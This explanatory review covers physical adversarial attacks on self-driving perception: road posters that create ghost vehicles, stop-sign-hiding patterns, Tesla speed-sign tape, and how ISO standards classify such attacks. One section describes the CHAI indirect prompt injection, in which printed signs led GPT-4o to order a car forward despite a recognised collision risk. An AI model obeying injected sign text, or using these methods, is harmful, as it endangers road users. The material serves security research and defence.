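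Some cars detect objects with cameras alone. Their 3D detectors must estimate distances from cues such as an object's size, its outline and where it meets the road. They then place a box for each object in a top-down view of the surroundings. A flat picture on the road can contain similar cues.

In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues used this weakness to create ghost vehicles with a method they call AdvRoad. Their posters look like ordinary asphalt and measure two metres by four, about the size of a car. The researchers photographed roads from a drone and trained one network to generate posters and another to tell the posters apart from more than 2,000 real pieces of road. They trained the generator to make posters that the second network classified as road but that caused a 3D detector to report a vehicle. They then adjusted each poster to suit the scene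 where it would be used.

They first added the posters digitally to street images from nuScenes, 7 to 10 metres from the car. Across six versions of three published detectors, a ghost vehicle appeared within two metres of the poster's centre in 37 to 63 per cent of attempts, and within half a metre in 8 to 29 per cent. A photograph of a real vehicle, added digitally to the road surface in the same way, produced a ghost vehicle within two metres in 6 to 45 per cent of attempts, depending on the detector. This suggests that an ordinary picture of a car, such as an advertisement on the road, might cause the same error by accident.

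An earlier, brightly patterned poster had worked better, with success rates of 91 and 83 per cent on two of the detectors, but it was easy to see. Its success rate also fell below 2 per cent after developers' usual remedy, a short round of retraining on images that contained the poster. AdvRoad, which can generate many different posters, still succeeded about 20 per cent of the time after similar retraining.

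For the physical test, Wang and colleagues printed a poster on banner fabric and trained a detector for their own camera, because 3D detectors depend on the camera's exact geometry. The success rate varied with the conditions:

| Condition | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Sunlit | 170 of 344 (49.4%) |
| Partly covered | 92 of 210 (43.8%) |
| Wrinkled | 103 of 256 (40.2%) |
| Shaded | 78 of 276 (28.3%) |
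| Indoors | 57 of 292 (19.5%) |

Wang and colleagues describe emergency braking and sudden lane changes as possible consequences, but they did not connect the detector to a planner. They also counted detections with a confidence as low as 0.1, and a stricter threshold would have removed some of the ghosts. They note that driving software may dismiss an object that appears in only one or two frames, and at 50 km/h a car covers the distance from 10 metres to 7 in about a fifth of a second. The attack seems more plausible against a slow car, which would have the poster in view for longer.

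### Text on a sign as an instruction

A vision-language model converts images and written instructions into the same internal form, and its language network generates an answer from both. A sentence on a sign can therefore affect the answer in much the same way as the developer's instructions. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker puts instructions into material the model is supposed to analyse.

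*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested signs carrying ordinary readable words, such as "Proceed", on drones and driving systems. A sign's colours can matter as well as its wording. In one example, the model ignored a "Proceed" sign and stopped for pedestrians, but obeyed the same word in different colours. The attack therefore optimises both. It uses a language model to suggest short commands, tries them on the target model and uses the results to get better suggestions. It then searches for the combination of wording and colours that works best across many images. This black-box attack needs only the target's answers, but the paper assumes that the attacker knows the developer's instructions to the model.

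The driving test used questions from DriveLM, a published driving method in which a model answers questions about six camera images before choosing an action. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model with openly available weights. Neither had been trained specifically for driving. When the researchers added the signs digitally to nuScenes images, GPT-4o chose the attacker's action in 81.8 per cent of attempts. The rate was almost the same on images not used to design the signs.

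They also printed signs meant to make the model order the car forward, and photographed them from a small robot car while a second robot blocked its way. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| Test | Model | Without a sign | With a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM questions, new street images | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| DriveLM questions, new street images | InternVL2.5 8B | 33.1% | 51.3% |
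| Robot car, sign on the robot ahead | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Robot car, sign on the robot ahead | InternVL2.5 8B | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign to one side | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Robot car, sign to one side | InternVL2.5 8B | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL was less vulnerable to the attack than its results suggest. In the street images, it already gave the attacker's answer a third of the time without any sign, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. The effect on GPT-4o was much larger. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's greater skill at reading text, which would mean that better perception can make this attack more effective.

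GPT-4o's explanations support that interpretation. In the robot test, it transcribed the sign correctly, recognised the robot ahead and noted the risk of a collision. It still ordered the car forward because the sign suggested that this was safe. A stop-sign sticker makes a detector misread the scene, whereas GPT-4o read the scene correctly but wrongly treated the sign as authoritative. Such explanations may be unreliable, but the high success rates show that the signs changed the answers.

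The attack also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English ("Turn izquierda"), which could make a sign less obvious to some passers-by. Teaching cars to ignore text would create other dangers, since they have to obey stop signs and road workers' handheld signs. Burbano and colleagues argue that the model should instead judge whether an instruction suits the situation. They suggest filters and additional training as defences but have not tested them.

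### Small patches that suggest a stop sign

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *PhysPatch*, attacked similar models without readable text, trying to make them report a stop sign that was not there. Their patches are hard to see because they cover about 1 per cent of the image and change each pixel by no more than 16 of its 255 brightness levels.

The researchers could not inspect most of the models they wanted to attack, so they designed the patches on three versions of CLIP, a public network that represents images and text in a common form. This approach relies on patches designed on CLIP also working against the other models. For each driving scene, the researchers generated a second picture that contained a stop sign, then adjusted the patch to bring CLIP's representation of the scene closer to that of the second picture. They used GPT-4o to help choose where each patch could plausibly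 go in the scene.

Guo and colleagues tested twelve general-purpose models on 992 nuScenes images and asked each to describe the object most likely to affect the car's next decision. The attack made Qwen2.5-VL-max report a false stop sign in 10.9 per cent of cases, the lowest rate, and GPT-4o in 40.3 per cent, the highest. The rate was 14.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 25.4 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of the models reported the false sign on the unaltered images. GPT-4o also judged whether each attack had succeeded, which is a weakness in the method, but two openly available models had similar rates of 37 and 38 per cent.

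A defence designed to find and remove patches lowered GPT-4o's rate from 40.3 to 16.8 per cent. Blurring the image slightly had almost no effect.

There is much less evidence from real-world tests. Guo and colleagues tried the attack in ten real street scenes and show one success, but give no success rate. They also designed a separate patch for each nuScenes image, which a real attacker could do only by knowing in advance roughly what the camera would see. Burbano and colleagues measured how much this knowledge can matter in a drone-landing task. Signs designed for a single image succeeded 84 per cent of the time on that image but 48 per cent of the time on new ones. Signs designed for many images succeeded about 71 per cent of the time on new ones.

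Guo and colleagues left out driving-specific models because they considered them too closely fitted to particular data sets. Those models are closer to what a car would use, and the results from general-purpose models do not show whether training for driving would make the patches more or less effective.

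## Whether a fooled detector makes the vehicle behave dangerously

Most of the stop-sign experiments ended when a detector gave a wrong output, which researchers call component-level success. System-level success means the vehicle behaves dangerously or breaks a traffic rule, for instance by driving over a stop line. To measure it, researchers have to connect the detector to a tracker, a planner and brakes, in a real car or a simulator, and let the car's movement determine what the camera records next.

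Few researchers test whether a fooled detector makes the vehicle behave dangerously. In *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) reviewed 53 papers and found such system-level tests for only 25.4 per cent of the attacks and defences. For camera-based object detection, the most studied target, the figure was 7.4 per cent. In similar reviews of attacks on drones and on speech recognition, the figures were 100 and 94 per cent. One reason is that a suitable test vehicle can cost about $250,000. Chi and colleagues say that simulators and open-source driving software allow many more trials.

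Some recent papers still test only the detector. Zhu and colleagues used a driving simulator in 2026 only to produce images for their detectors. In *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, Liao, Yan and colleagues simulated an attack that injects electromagnetic signals into a camera's circuits and leaves coloured strips across the image. In clear weather, the most severe version lowered three networks' object detection scores from 0.76–0.80 to 0.25–0.29, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their scores for recognising the drivable road fell much less, from about 0.91 to 0.79. Neither score measures whether a car would have braked in time.

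### How long a sign must stay hidden

The car in the earlier example, which needs about 32 metres to stop from 50 km/h with gentle braking at 3 m/s², is now approaching a stop line at that speed. We assume that the detector can first recognise the sign when the car is 45 metres from the line, that the camera takes 20 frames a second, and that the computer and brakes respond instantly. The car travels about 0.7 metres between frames.

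To prevent a gentle stop, something must hide the sign from 45 metres down to 32. That takes 0.9 seconds, or about 19 successive frames. The car could still stop by braking harder:

| Braking | Stopping distance | Where the detector must miss the sign | Successive frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 32 m | From 45 to 32 m | About 19 |
| 6 m/s² | 16 m | From 45 to 16 m | About 42 |

A car that has not begun to brake by 16 metres will cross the line even if it then detects the sign. The numbers are the same whether glare or a sticker hides the sign, but they depend heavily on the assumptions. For example, if the computer and brakes together take half a second to respond, gentle braking has to start at 39 metres, and about nine missed frames are enough to prevent it.

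How much a tracker affects whether a fooled detector makes the vehicle behave dangerously depends on the tracker's settings. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists settings from published systems. Apollo starts a track after 4 detections in a row and deletes it after 6 misses in a row, while one research tracker also needs 4 detections but waits for 40 misses.

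The requirement for four detections in a row helps an attacker, who no longer has to hide the sign in every frame. If the detector recognises the sign in half the frames, at random, the chance of four detections in a row is about 46 per cent over 19 frames and 77 per cent over 42. If it recognises the sign in only one frame in ten, the chance over 19 frames falls to about one in 700.

Once a track exists, the tracker keeps it for a while without new detections, which helps the car. Suppose the detector recognises the sign in the first four frames and never again. With Apollo's settings, the tracker deletes the sign when the car is still 39 metres from the line, and the car never brakes. With the 40-miss setting, the car starts to brake at 32 metres. The tracker deletes the sign when the car is about 17 metres from the line and has slowed to 37 km/h, and the car may then speed up again and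 cross the line. If the tracker kept the sign until the car had passed it, those first four frames would be enough for a normal stop.

### Stop-sign attacks in simulated cars

Shen and colleagues tested three attacks, published by Eykholt, Chen and Zhao and their colleagues, on a simulated car with a complete driving system. They ran the tests at speeds from 16 to 48 km/h, in three kinds of weather and three kinds of light. Chen's pattern hid the stop sign from the detector in more than 90 per cent of frames within 10 metres. At 16 km/h, each of the other two hid it at least once for 50 consecutive frames. Yet those two never made the car cross the stop line, and Chen's did so only at 16 km/h.

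Most of this is due to the tracker, which had already recorded the sign from further away. The car acted on that record when the detector later failed. At 16 km/h the car spent more frames close to the sign, so Chen's pattern caused enough misses in a row for the tracker to delete its record of the sign. Shen and colleagues compared simulated detections with those from 20 real drives past one of the patterns and found an average correlation of 0.75, which suggests that the simulator was a reasonable stand-in for the camera.

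Wang and colleagues used more realistic camera data. They printed altered stop signs at full size, stood them at the roadside and filmed them with a phone from 45 metres to 4 metres away, along the line a car would drive. They measured how often each detector found the sign in nine distance bands. They then simulated a car and randomly removed its stop-sign detections to match those rates. The car had a Kalman-filter tracker, Apollo's lane-following planner and standard controllers for steering and speed. They tested five combinations of attack and detector at 40, 48 and 56 km/h (25, 30 and 35 mph), with ten runs for each speed.

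Depending on the combination, the patterns hid the sign in 5 to 71 per cent of frames on average across the nine bands, but none made the car run the sign. In one case, YOLO v3 still detected the altered sign in 90.4 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres, just before the car had to brake from 48 km/h.

The 71 per cent average miss rate for Eykholt and colleagues' method on YOLO v2 shows how a component-level average can mislead. Five of the nine distance bands are more than 20 metres away, where YOLO v2 did not find an ordinary stop sign either, yet they count as nearly perfect successes for the attack. Over the four nearer bands, the average miss rate was 35 per cent. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one, so the pattern had an effect only within 10 metres, which was too late.

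The absence of any violations also depends on how hard the car can brake. Wang and colleagues' stopping distances imply braking of about 6 m/s². When they limited braking to 3.4 m/s² in a separate test on YOLO v5 at 56 km/h, one of the unchanged attacks made the car run the sign in 20 per cent of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50 per cent with Autoware.AI's. They do not give a rate for an ordinary sign under the same conditions. With braking limited this way, the car needs about 36 metres to stop, and YOLO v5 detected an ordinary sign in only a quarter of frames between 35 and 40 metres, so the car might sometimes have crossed the line without any attack.

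### Designing the pattern around the car

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for how a car moves. They changed which views the attack averages over, a choice that had made a large difference in the earlier sticker experiments.

The new design weights each apparent size of the sign by how often the camera records it, whereas earlier designers usually gave all sizes equal weight. A sign of width *L* at distance *D* appears in the image with a width of *s* = *fL*/*D*, where *f* is the camera's focal length. If the car moves at constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has a width near *s* is proportional to 1/*s*². The camera therefore records the sign at about 50 pixels wide four times as often as at about 100 pixels wide.

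It also leaves out distances where a miss cannot affect the outcome. It includes only those from the car's shortest stopping distance to the point where the detector starts to recognise an ordinary sign. An effective pattern is easier to make when it has to work over a narrower range.

The table shows how often the car ran the sign. The YOLO v2 pattern uses Eykholt and colleagues' method, and the others use an attack published in 2022.

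| Detector | Speed | Original pattern | Redesigned pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 40 km/h | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v3 | 40 km/h | 0% | 40% |
| YOLO v3 | 48 km/h | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v5 | 40 km/h | 0% | 10% |
| YOLO v5 | 48 km/h | 0% | 80% |
| YOLO v5 | 56 km/h | 0% | 100% |

On average, the redesign raised the violation rate from zero to about 72 per cent. Weighting the sizes alone raised it to 20 per cent, and restricting the distances alone to 28 per cent. The overall share of frames in which the detectors missed the sign rose by only 17 to 21 percentage points. Most of the increase came at the distances that matter for braking, where YOLO v2's miss rate rose from 33 to 85 per cent.

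The redesigned attack worked better at higher speeds because a faster car has to start braking further away, where the patterns are more effective. YOLO v5 missed the sign in 93 to 100 per cent of frames between 20 and 35 metres, and at 56 km/h the car needed about 20 metres to stop. At 40 km/h it needed about 10 metres, and the detector recovered before the car got that close. Even the 10 per cent in the table required an extra adjustment that made the pattern smoother.

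The table has gaps because Wang and colleagues left out speeds at which the car did not always stop for an ordinary sign. YOLO v2 therefore has results at only one speed. At higher speeds, its short detection range would be a functional insufficiency, dangerous even without an attack.

Attacks designed without regard to the car can still cause collisions. Wang and colleagues also tested a T-shirt, published in 2020, whose pattern hides the wearer from a detector. The simulated car hit the pedestrian in about 47 per cent of runs with the original shirt and in 82 per cent with a redesigned one. The original shirt hid the pedestrian from YOLO v2 in 86 per cent of frames at distances of 15 to 20 metres, close to where the car had to brake.

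All these redesigned attacks used white-box knowledge of the detector. The simulation also removed detections independently from frame to frame, but real misses probably come in runs because consecutive views of the sign look similar. Since a tracker counts runs, this simplification could raise or lower the violation rates. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the attack would work on a real car.

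### Speed-limit signs and production Teslas

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported in 2019 that altered speed-limit signs, designed without access to the car's software, consistently fooled a commercial recognition system in real driving. The test covered only perception, not how the car behaved in response.

A test by the security company McAfee also affected a car's speed. McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes 18 months of work on cameras made by Mobileye, a large supplier of driver-assistance systems. The researchers began with stop signs but switched to speed limit signs because cars of the time did not brake automatically for stop signs. They designed four stickers to fool their own neural network and put them on a 35 mph sign, which the cameras in two 2016 Teslas also misread.

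The researchers then removed stickers one at a time to see when the attack would fail, but it never did. A single piece of black tape about 5 centimetres long, which extended the middle bar of the 3, was enough to make the camera read 85. The researchers say many people who saw the sign did not realise anyone had altered it. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reports that the misread limit went to the automatic cruise control and that both cars sped up by 50 mph.

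The attack changed how a production car behaved, and it required no computed pattern. But it affected one older camera, and a driver supervising the cruise control could have braked. McAfee reports that Mobileye said newer versions of the camera handled such cases, but that neither Mobileye nor the carmaker planned to fix the older ones. Missy Cummings, then a robotics professor at Duke University, told Fortune (2020) that the weakness was not specific to the two companies. Steve Povolny of McAfee suggested in Dark Reading's *Researchers Fool Smart Car Camera with a 2-Inch Piece of Electrical Tape* that such problems would become "very real" within 10 to 20 years, when people no longer supervised the systems.

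### Four newer cars

Ningfei Wang of the University of California, Irvine, who led the simulation study, also led a test of four production cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, do not say which car gave which result, but all four are among five models from Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai.

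The researchers reproduced the three published hiding attacks that had already worked on unfamiliar networks in physical tests. They designed each attack on two public detectors because they could not inspect the cars' software. They tested 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign and car. They drove past each altered sign three times at 8 km/h on the roof of a car park, and counted a success if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. They did not test whether the car would brake.

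The attacks failed in 28 of the 30 combinations. The other two combinations both used stop signs and the car that recognised both types of sign, and the attacks succeeded in all three runs of each. The overall success rate was therefore 6.7 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers' transfer tests. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. They could not have relied on a map to do so, because the signs were put up only for the test.

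Wang and colleagues then found that some of the cars stored detected signs for an unusually long time. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign stored after 60 seconds, and cleared a stop sign or displayed a new speed limit only as they passed the spot. A hiding attack on such a car has to work throughout the approach, because the car can store a sign after detecting it for a second or less.

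To estimate the effect, they divide an approach into *m* stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign. If an attack succeeds in each stretch with probability *x*, independently of the others:

probability of hiding a real sign = *x*^*m*

probability of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − *x*)^*m*

If an attack has a 50 per cent success rate in each of five stretches, it hides a real sign only 3 per cent of the time but creates a false one 97 per cent of the time. Applying the full formula to white-box stop-sign tests reduced the hiding rates of the three attacks from 57, 87 and 48 per cent to 7, 45 and 5 per cent. For false stop signs made with Zhao and colleagues' method, the formula gave a success rate of 88 per cent, or 64 per cent on networks that the designer could not inspect. Successes in neighbouring stretches may tend to occur together, which would make hiding a sign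 easier than calculated here.

Long memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the car without it resisted all six versions of the stop-sign attack and the only car the attacks fooled had it. Wang and colleagues call long memory one potential major factor. They also suggest that manufacturers may tune their systems to avoid false alarms or use older network designs, which could explain why one car was easier to fool than the public detectors. They could not check any of this because the cars' software is closed.

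### Are published success rates too high?

Attack success rates averaged over frames usually overstate how often a car would run a stop sign. They count misses at distances where the detector cannot see even an ordinary sign, and misses after the tracker has already recorded the sign. Both simulation studies found attacks with high component-level success rates that never made a car cross the stop line. The evidence is less independent than it looks, because the two simulation studies and the production-car study came from overlapping teams at Irvine.

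The failures do not show that cars are safe from a better-designed attack. Changing two aspects of the design made attacks that had never worked in simulation usually succeed. The lane and fusion attacks that made simulated cars crash almost every time were also tested with the rest of the driving software running. The production-car study left out the redesigned stop-sign patterns because it selected only attacks that had already transferred to unfamiliar networks, so its low success rate applies to older patterns.

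The production-car tests may also understate how well the attack would work at a real junction at 50 km/h, because the cars were moving slowly. From about 50 metres away, a car at 8 km/h has 22 seconds to recognise and memorise the sign, while a car at 50 km/h has less than 4 seconds. If a pattern had a 90 per cent chance of hiding the sign in any one second, it would keep the sign hidden for 22 seconds about 10 per cent of the time, but for 4 seconds about 66 per cent of the time.

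The 6.7 per cent figure combines two patterns that worked every time on one model with others that never worked on any model, so it does not give the chance that a particular car will miss an altered sign. Three runs are too few to establish a rate of 100 per cent, but an attacker with access to a particular model could test patterns on it in private and use only one that worked. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested only four models, each from a different brand.

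Component-level rates can also understate the danger. A poster may produce a false stop sign in only a few frames, but a car that memorises signs could keep the false sign in memory until it has driven past. If the car brakes automatically for stop signs, it may then stop where the drivers behind have no reason to expect it.

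## How standards and taxonomies separate accidents from attacks

Carmakers follow one set of standards for safety and another for cybersecurity, and the two measure risk differently. A developer who finds that a neural network misses a stop sign with a sticker on it has to decide which set applies.

### Definitions of safety and security

Engineers commonly define safety as protection from accidental harm and security as protection from deliberate harm. *The SEMA Referential Framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) compares definitions from different industries and describes both this distinction and another that ignores intent, in which security means protecting a system from its environment and safety means protecting the environment from the system.

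Glare on a stop sign is a safety problem and a sticker on the sign is a security problem if the categories are defined by intent. If they are defined by the direction of harm, to the car or from it, both cases begin as security problems, because something outside the car disturbs its perception, and become safety problems when the car endangers somebody at the junction.

The main car safety standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, define their subjects without mentioning accidents. ISO 26262's definition concerns risk from malfunctions, so it would still cover the risk if an intruder made a brake controller malfunction.

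*Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), the joint ISO and SAE International standard ISO/SAE 21434, introduces intent by defining an attack as a set of deliberate actions. It describes the analysis as a study of what "abstract adversarial actors with malicious intent" might do.

### Malice as one attribute of a fault

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) treats malice as a minor branch of a larger scheme. It defines safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment, without reference to the cause. Its definition of "fault" is broader than that of ISO 26262 and covers any presumed cause of an error, so glare, a sticker and a design flaw can all be faults.

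Their scheme sorts faults by eight two-way distinctions:

- whether the fault arises in development or in operation
- whether it is inside or outside the system
- whether it is natural or human-made
- whether it affects hardware or software
- whether its author had a malicious objective
- whether its author acted deliberately
- whether it came from an accident or from incompetence
- whether it is permanent or transient

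Eight such distinctions allow 2⁸ = 256 combinations, of which Avizienis and colleagues consider 31 likely. Many of the others make no sense because, for example, a natural fault such as one caused by sunlight has no objective.

Glare and a hostile sticker on a road sign both arise outside the car, during operation. Glare is natural and passes within minutes, while the sticker is human-made, deliberate and malicious, and stays until somebody removes it. The scheme treats malice and deliberateness as separate distinctions, so it can also classify the case of a shopkeeper who deliberately tapes an advertisement over part of the sign but means no harm.

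Avizienis and colleagues add that an external fault can cause an error only if the system already has a vulnerability, which they define as an internal fault that lets the external one do damage. A sign missed because of a sticker therefore involves at least two faults, the malicious sticker and the network's brittleness, which is an ordinary development fault. This means there is no single answer to whether the fault was malicious. If the same network also misses signs in low sun, the internal fault may be the same one.

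Microsoft's *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019) instead divides failures mainly by intent. It lists eleven intentional failures, in which an adversary tries to subvert the system, and six unintentional ones. Physical adversarial examples are on the intentional list. The unintentional list includes common corruptions, such as noisy or tilted images, and distributional shift, in which a system meets conditions unlike those it was tested in. A sign missed in low sun could be classed as either a common corruption or distributional shift.

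Microsoft also records whether each intentional failure violates the usual technical notion of access or authorisation, and it says that physical adversarial examples do not. Somebody can put a sticker on a sign without using a password or breaking into a computer, which is one reason this kind of attack fits awkwardly into rules written with intruders in mind.

The Microsoft taxonomy is convenient for planning because a team can check whether it has prepared for each of the seventeen entries. It is harder to use after an incident. An engineer who knows only that the car missed a sign must find out what was on the sign and why before choosing between the lists of intentional and unintentional failures. Avizienis and colleagues' scheme allows a partial answer, such as "external, operational, origin unknown".

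### How ISO 21448 divides the causes of harm

In the introduction to ISO 21448, ISO gives a table that matches causes of hazardous events with standards. Slightly condensed, it reads as follows:

| Cause | Source | Standards |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in electrical and electronic systems | System | ISO 26262 |
| Functional insufficiencies, including those of AI algorithms | System | ISO 21448 |
| Controls and displays that confuse or overload the user | System | ISO 21448; a European statement of principles |
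| The technology itself, such as eye damage from a lidar beam | System | Specific standards, such as IEC 60825 |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse by the user or other road participants | External | ISO 21448; ISO 26262 |
| Attacks that exploit the vehicle's security vulnerabilities | External | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| Active infrastructure, communication between vehicles, external systems | External | ISO 21448; ISO 20077; ISO 26262; IEC 61508 |
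| Surroundings, such as other road users, passive infrastructure, weather and electromagnetic interference | External | ISO 21448; ISO 26262; standards on electrical disturbances |

The table lists ISO 21448 for every external cause except attacks, which fall under ISO/SAE 21434 alone. Each of the other external causes can fall under several standards at once.

The classification of electromagnetic interference depends on intent. A powerful radio transmitter near the road may accidentally disturb a camera's circuits, which the table lists under surroundings. Liao and colleagues simulated an attacker causing such interference deliberately. The physical process could be identical, but the deliberate version would belong in the row for attacks, at least if the camera's susceptibility counts as a security vulnerability.

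Two of the exclusions in the scope clause of ISO 21448 concern deliberate acts. One covers cybersecurity threats, and the other covers "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use", which the standard calls feature abuse. A plausible example of feature abuse is a driver climbing into the back seat while a Level 2 feature is steering. Reasonably foreseeable misuse stays in scope, so developers following the standard still have to consider drivers who merely stop paying attention.

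### Applying the rules to a sticker

A stop sign is passive infrastructure because it transmits nothing, so it counts as part of the car's surroundings, as do faded paint, snow and graffiti on the sign. The row for surroundings applies regardless of how the infrastructure got into its current condition. Read alone, that row places a sign with a sticker on it under ISO 21448, no matter who put the sticker there.

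The row for misuse might also apply. People have long put stickers on road signs, so a developer can foresee it, and the row covers misuse by "other road participants" as well as users. But the introduction refers to misuse of the intended functionality, and someone who puts a sticker on a sign is not using the car's functions. ISO also excludes "intentional alterations made to the system's operation" from foreseeable misuse. A sticker alters the sign but not the car's hardware or software, so whether it alters the system's operation depends on how broadly one reads that phrase.

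Feature abuse is a poor fit. The attacker acts deliberately, but the passengers are using the car exactly as its maker intended.

ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats. If brittleness in a sign detector counts as a vehicle security vulnerability, then a sticker placed on a sign to mislead the detector is an attack, and the standard does not cover it. The standard would still cover the same sticker if a child had put it there as decoration. Nobody touches the vehicle in either case, and a developer planning for stickers cannot know which kind the car will encounter.

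The table has no rule for a cause that fits several rows. The scope clause probably takes precedence, because the introduction to an ISO standard sets no requirements. If so, the exclusion applies once someone has established that the sticker is a cybersecurity threat, a term that refers readers to the other standard.

### Does ISO/SAE 21434 cover a roadside object?

ISO/SAE 21434 applies to electrical and electronic systems in series production road vehicles, including their components and interfaces. ISO excludes systems outside the vehicle, such as back-end servers, from the standard's scope, although developers may take them into account. A stop sign is neither electronic nor part of a vehicle, so the standard does not make anyone responsible for protecting it.

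The camera and the software that reads the sign are in the vehicle, however, and the standard's definitions can describe an attack that reaches them through a sign. An "asset" is anything of value with properties worth protecting, such as confidentiality, integrity or availability. A "threat scenario" is a potential cause of damage to those properties. A "weakness" is a defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour, and it becomes a "vulnerability" if an attacker can exploit it. These terms correspond closely to the causal chain in ISO 21448:

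| What happens | In the terms of ISO 21448 | In the terms of ISO/SAE 21434 |
|---|---|---|
| The network is brittle | Functional insufficiency | Weakness, and a vulnerability if exploitable |
| A person puts a sticker on the sign | Triggering condition | Step in an attack path |
| The network misses the sign | Output insufficiency | Loss of the integrity of the car's sign recognition |
| The car crosses the line and endangers a cyclist | Hazardous behaviour | Damage scenario |

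The first example of a weakness in ISO/SAE 21434 is a missing requirement or specification, which would count as an insufficiency of specification under ISO 21448.

The entry for integrity is the least certain. In computer security, losing integrity usually means that somebody has changed data without permission. Here the camera has accurately recorded the scene, including the sticker, and the software has run as built, but its conclusion is wrong. One could argue that the sign recognition function is an asset, and that it loses integrity when an outsider can determine its output. ISO also says only that cybersecurity properties "include" the three familiar ones, which leaves room for another, such as correct perception.

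The standard's scope clause, definitions and general considerations do not mention roadside objects, deceived sensors or adversarial examples. The most defensible reading is that the standard covers an attack on the car that uses the sign, but not the sign itself. But a company could read "attack" as covering only intrusions into the car's electronics, and those clauses do not plainly contradict that reading.

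A company that adopts the narrow reading could leave the sticker out of both analyses. Its safety engineers might exclude it from ISO 21448 work because it is a cybersecurity threat, and its security engineers might exclude it because nobody breaks into the car. Even under the broad reading, the sticker could receive little attention. ISO/SAE 21434 rates risk by an attack's impact and feasibility, and it lets developers omit several of its requirements for threats with the lowest risk value. ISO notes that such threats may still have consequences and that developers treat them, "albeit potentially with less rigour".

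The standard does require companies to identify the disciplines that interact with cybersecurity and to set up channels for exchanging information with them, for example about threats, hazards and conflicting requirements. It lists information technology security, functional safety and privacy as examples of such disciplines, but not safety of the intended functionality, which would normally cover a missed sign. The list is not exhaustive, so a company can easily add it.

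Later editions of these standards could resolve some of this. ISO has marked ISO 21448 for revision, and the British Standards Institution lists ISO's *Road vehicles. Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) as current but under review.

### Is an adversarial patch a triggering condition?

Abrecht and colleagues classify both an adversarial patch and an unfamiliar sign as triggering conditions, and make no special provision for the attacker. They assume that people use the vehicle as intended. This rules out cases such as using a motorway system on a mountain road, but still allows for a patch on a sign.

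This treatment is practical because the people who train the network and design the sensor fusion would have to make the improvements even if the patch were classified as a cybersecurity matter.

*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, by Yan and Yin, divides driving safety into functional safety, cybersecurity and safety of the intended functionality. Yan and Yin say that research on adversarial examples usually belongs to cybersecurity, but they argue for connecting it to safety of the intended functionality. They write that altered signs and obstacles are part of the environment in which cars operate, and so belong with the rare scenarios that developers struggle to cover. They also point to the need for networks that are both robust and small enough for a car's computer, and to the link between a network's robustness and the uncertainty in its output.

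A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that makes a network fail on many different images. Yan and Yin suggest that developers could use such patterns to imitate bad weather and sensor failures in ordinary safety tests. This needs checking against real weather, because a pattern that lowers a detector's score as much as fog does may still make it miss different objects than fog would.

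Another tool they recommend, randomised smoothing, gives a guarantee that holds whether or not anybody meant to cause the change. The software adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose the leading label has a probability of at least *p*<sub>A</sub> and every other label at most *p*<sub>B</sub>. The answer then stays the same for any change to the image smaller than

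*R* = (*σ*/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*<sub>A</sub>) − Φ⁻¹(*p*<sub>B</sub>))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With *σ* = 0.5, *p*<sub>A</sub> = 0.9 and *p*<sub>B</sub> = 0.1, *R* is about 0.64.

The size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in its colour values, which here range from 0 to 1. A colour image 32 pixels square has 3,072 values, so brightening each by 0.1 is a change of about 5.5. A sticker that covers a fifth of the image and shifts the values there by 0.5 is a change of about 12.4. Both are far above the 0.64 limit in this example, so the guarantee would not cover the sticker or even a modest change in the light. Smoothing works the same way for accidents and attacks, but it may not protect against the changes of either kind that matter at a junction.

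*Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) goes further than Yan and Yin by applying the improvement process of the earlier, 2019 version of ISO 21448 to sensor attacks. Repeatedly finding hazards and changing the functions produces performance requirements for the sensors at the design stage. Developers can use the evaluation to check which parts of the system fail, and whether the whole stays safe, when some of its sensors are compromised, and they could check the same things for a sensor covered in mud.

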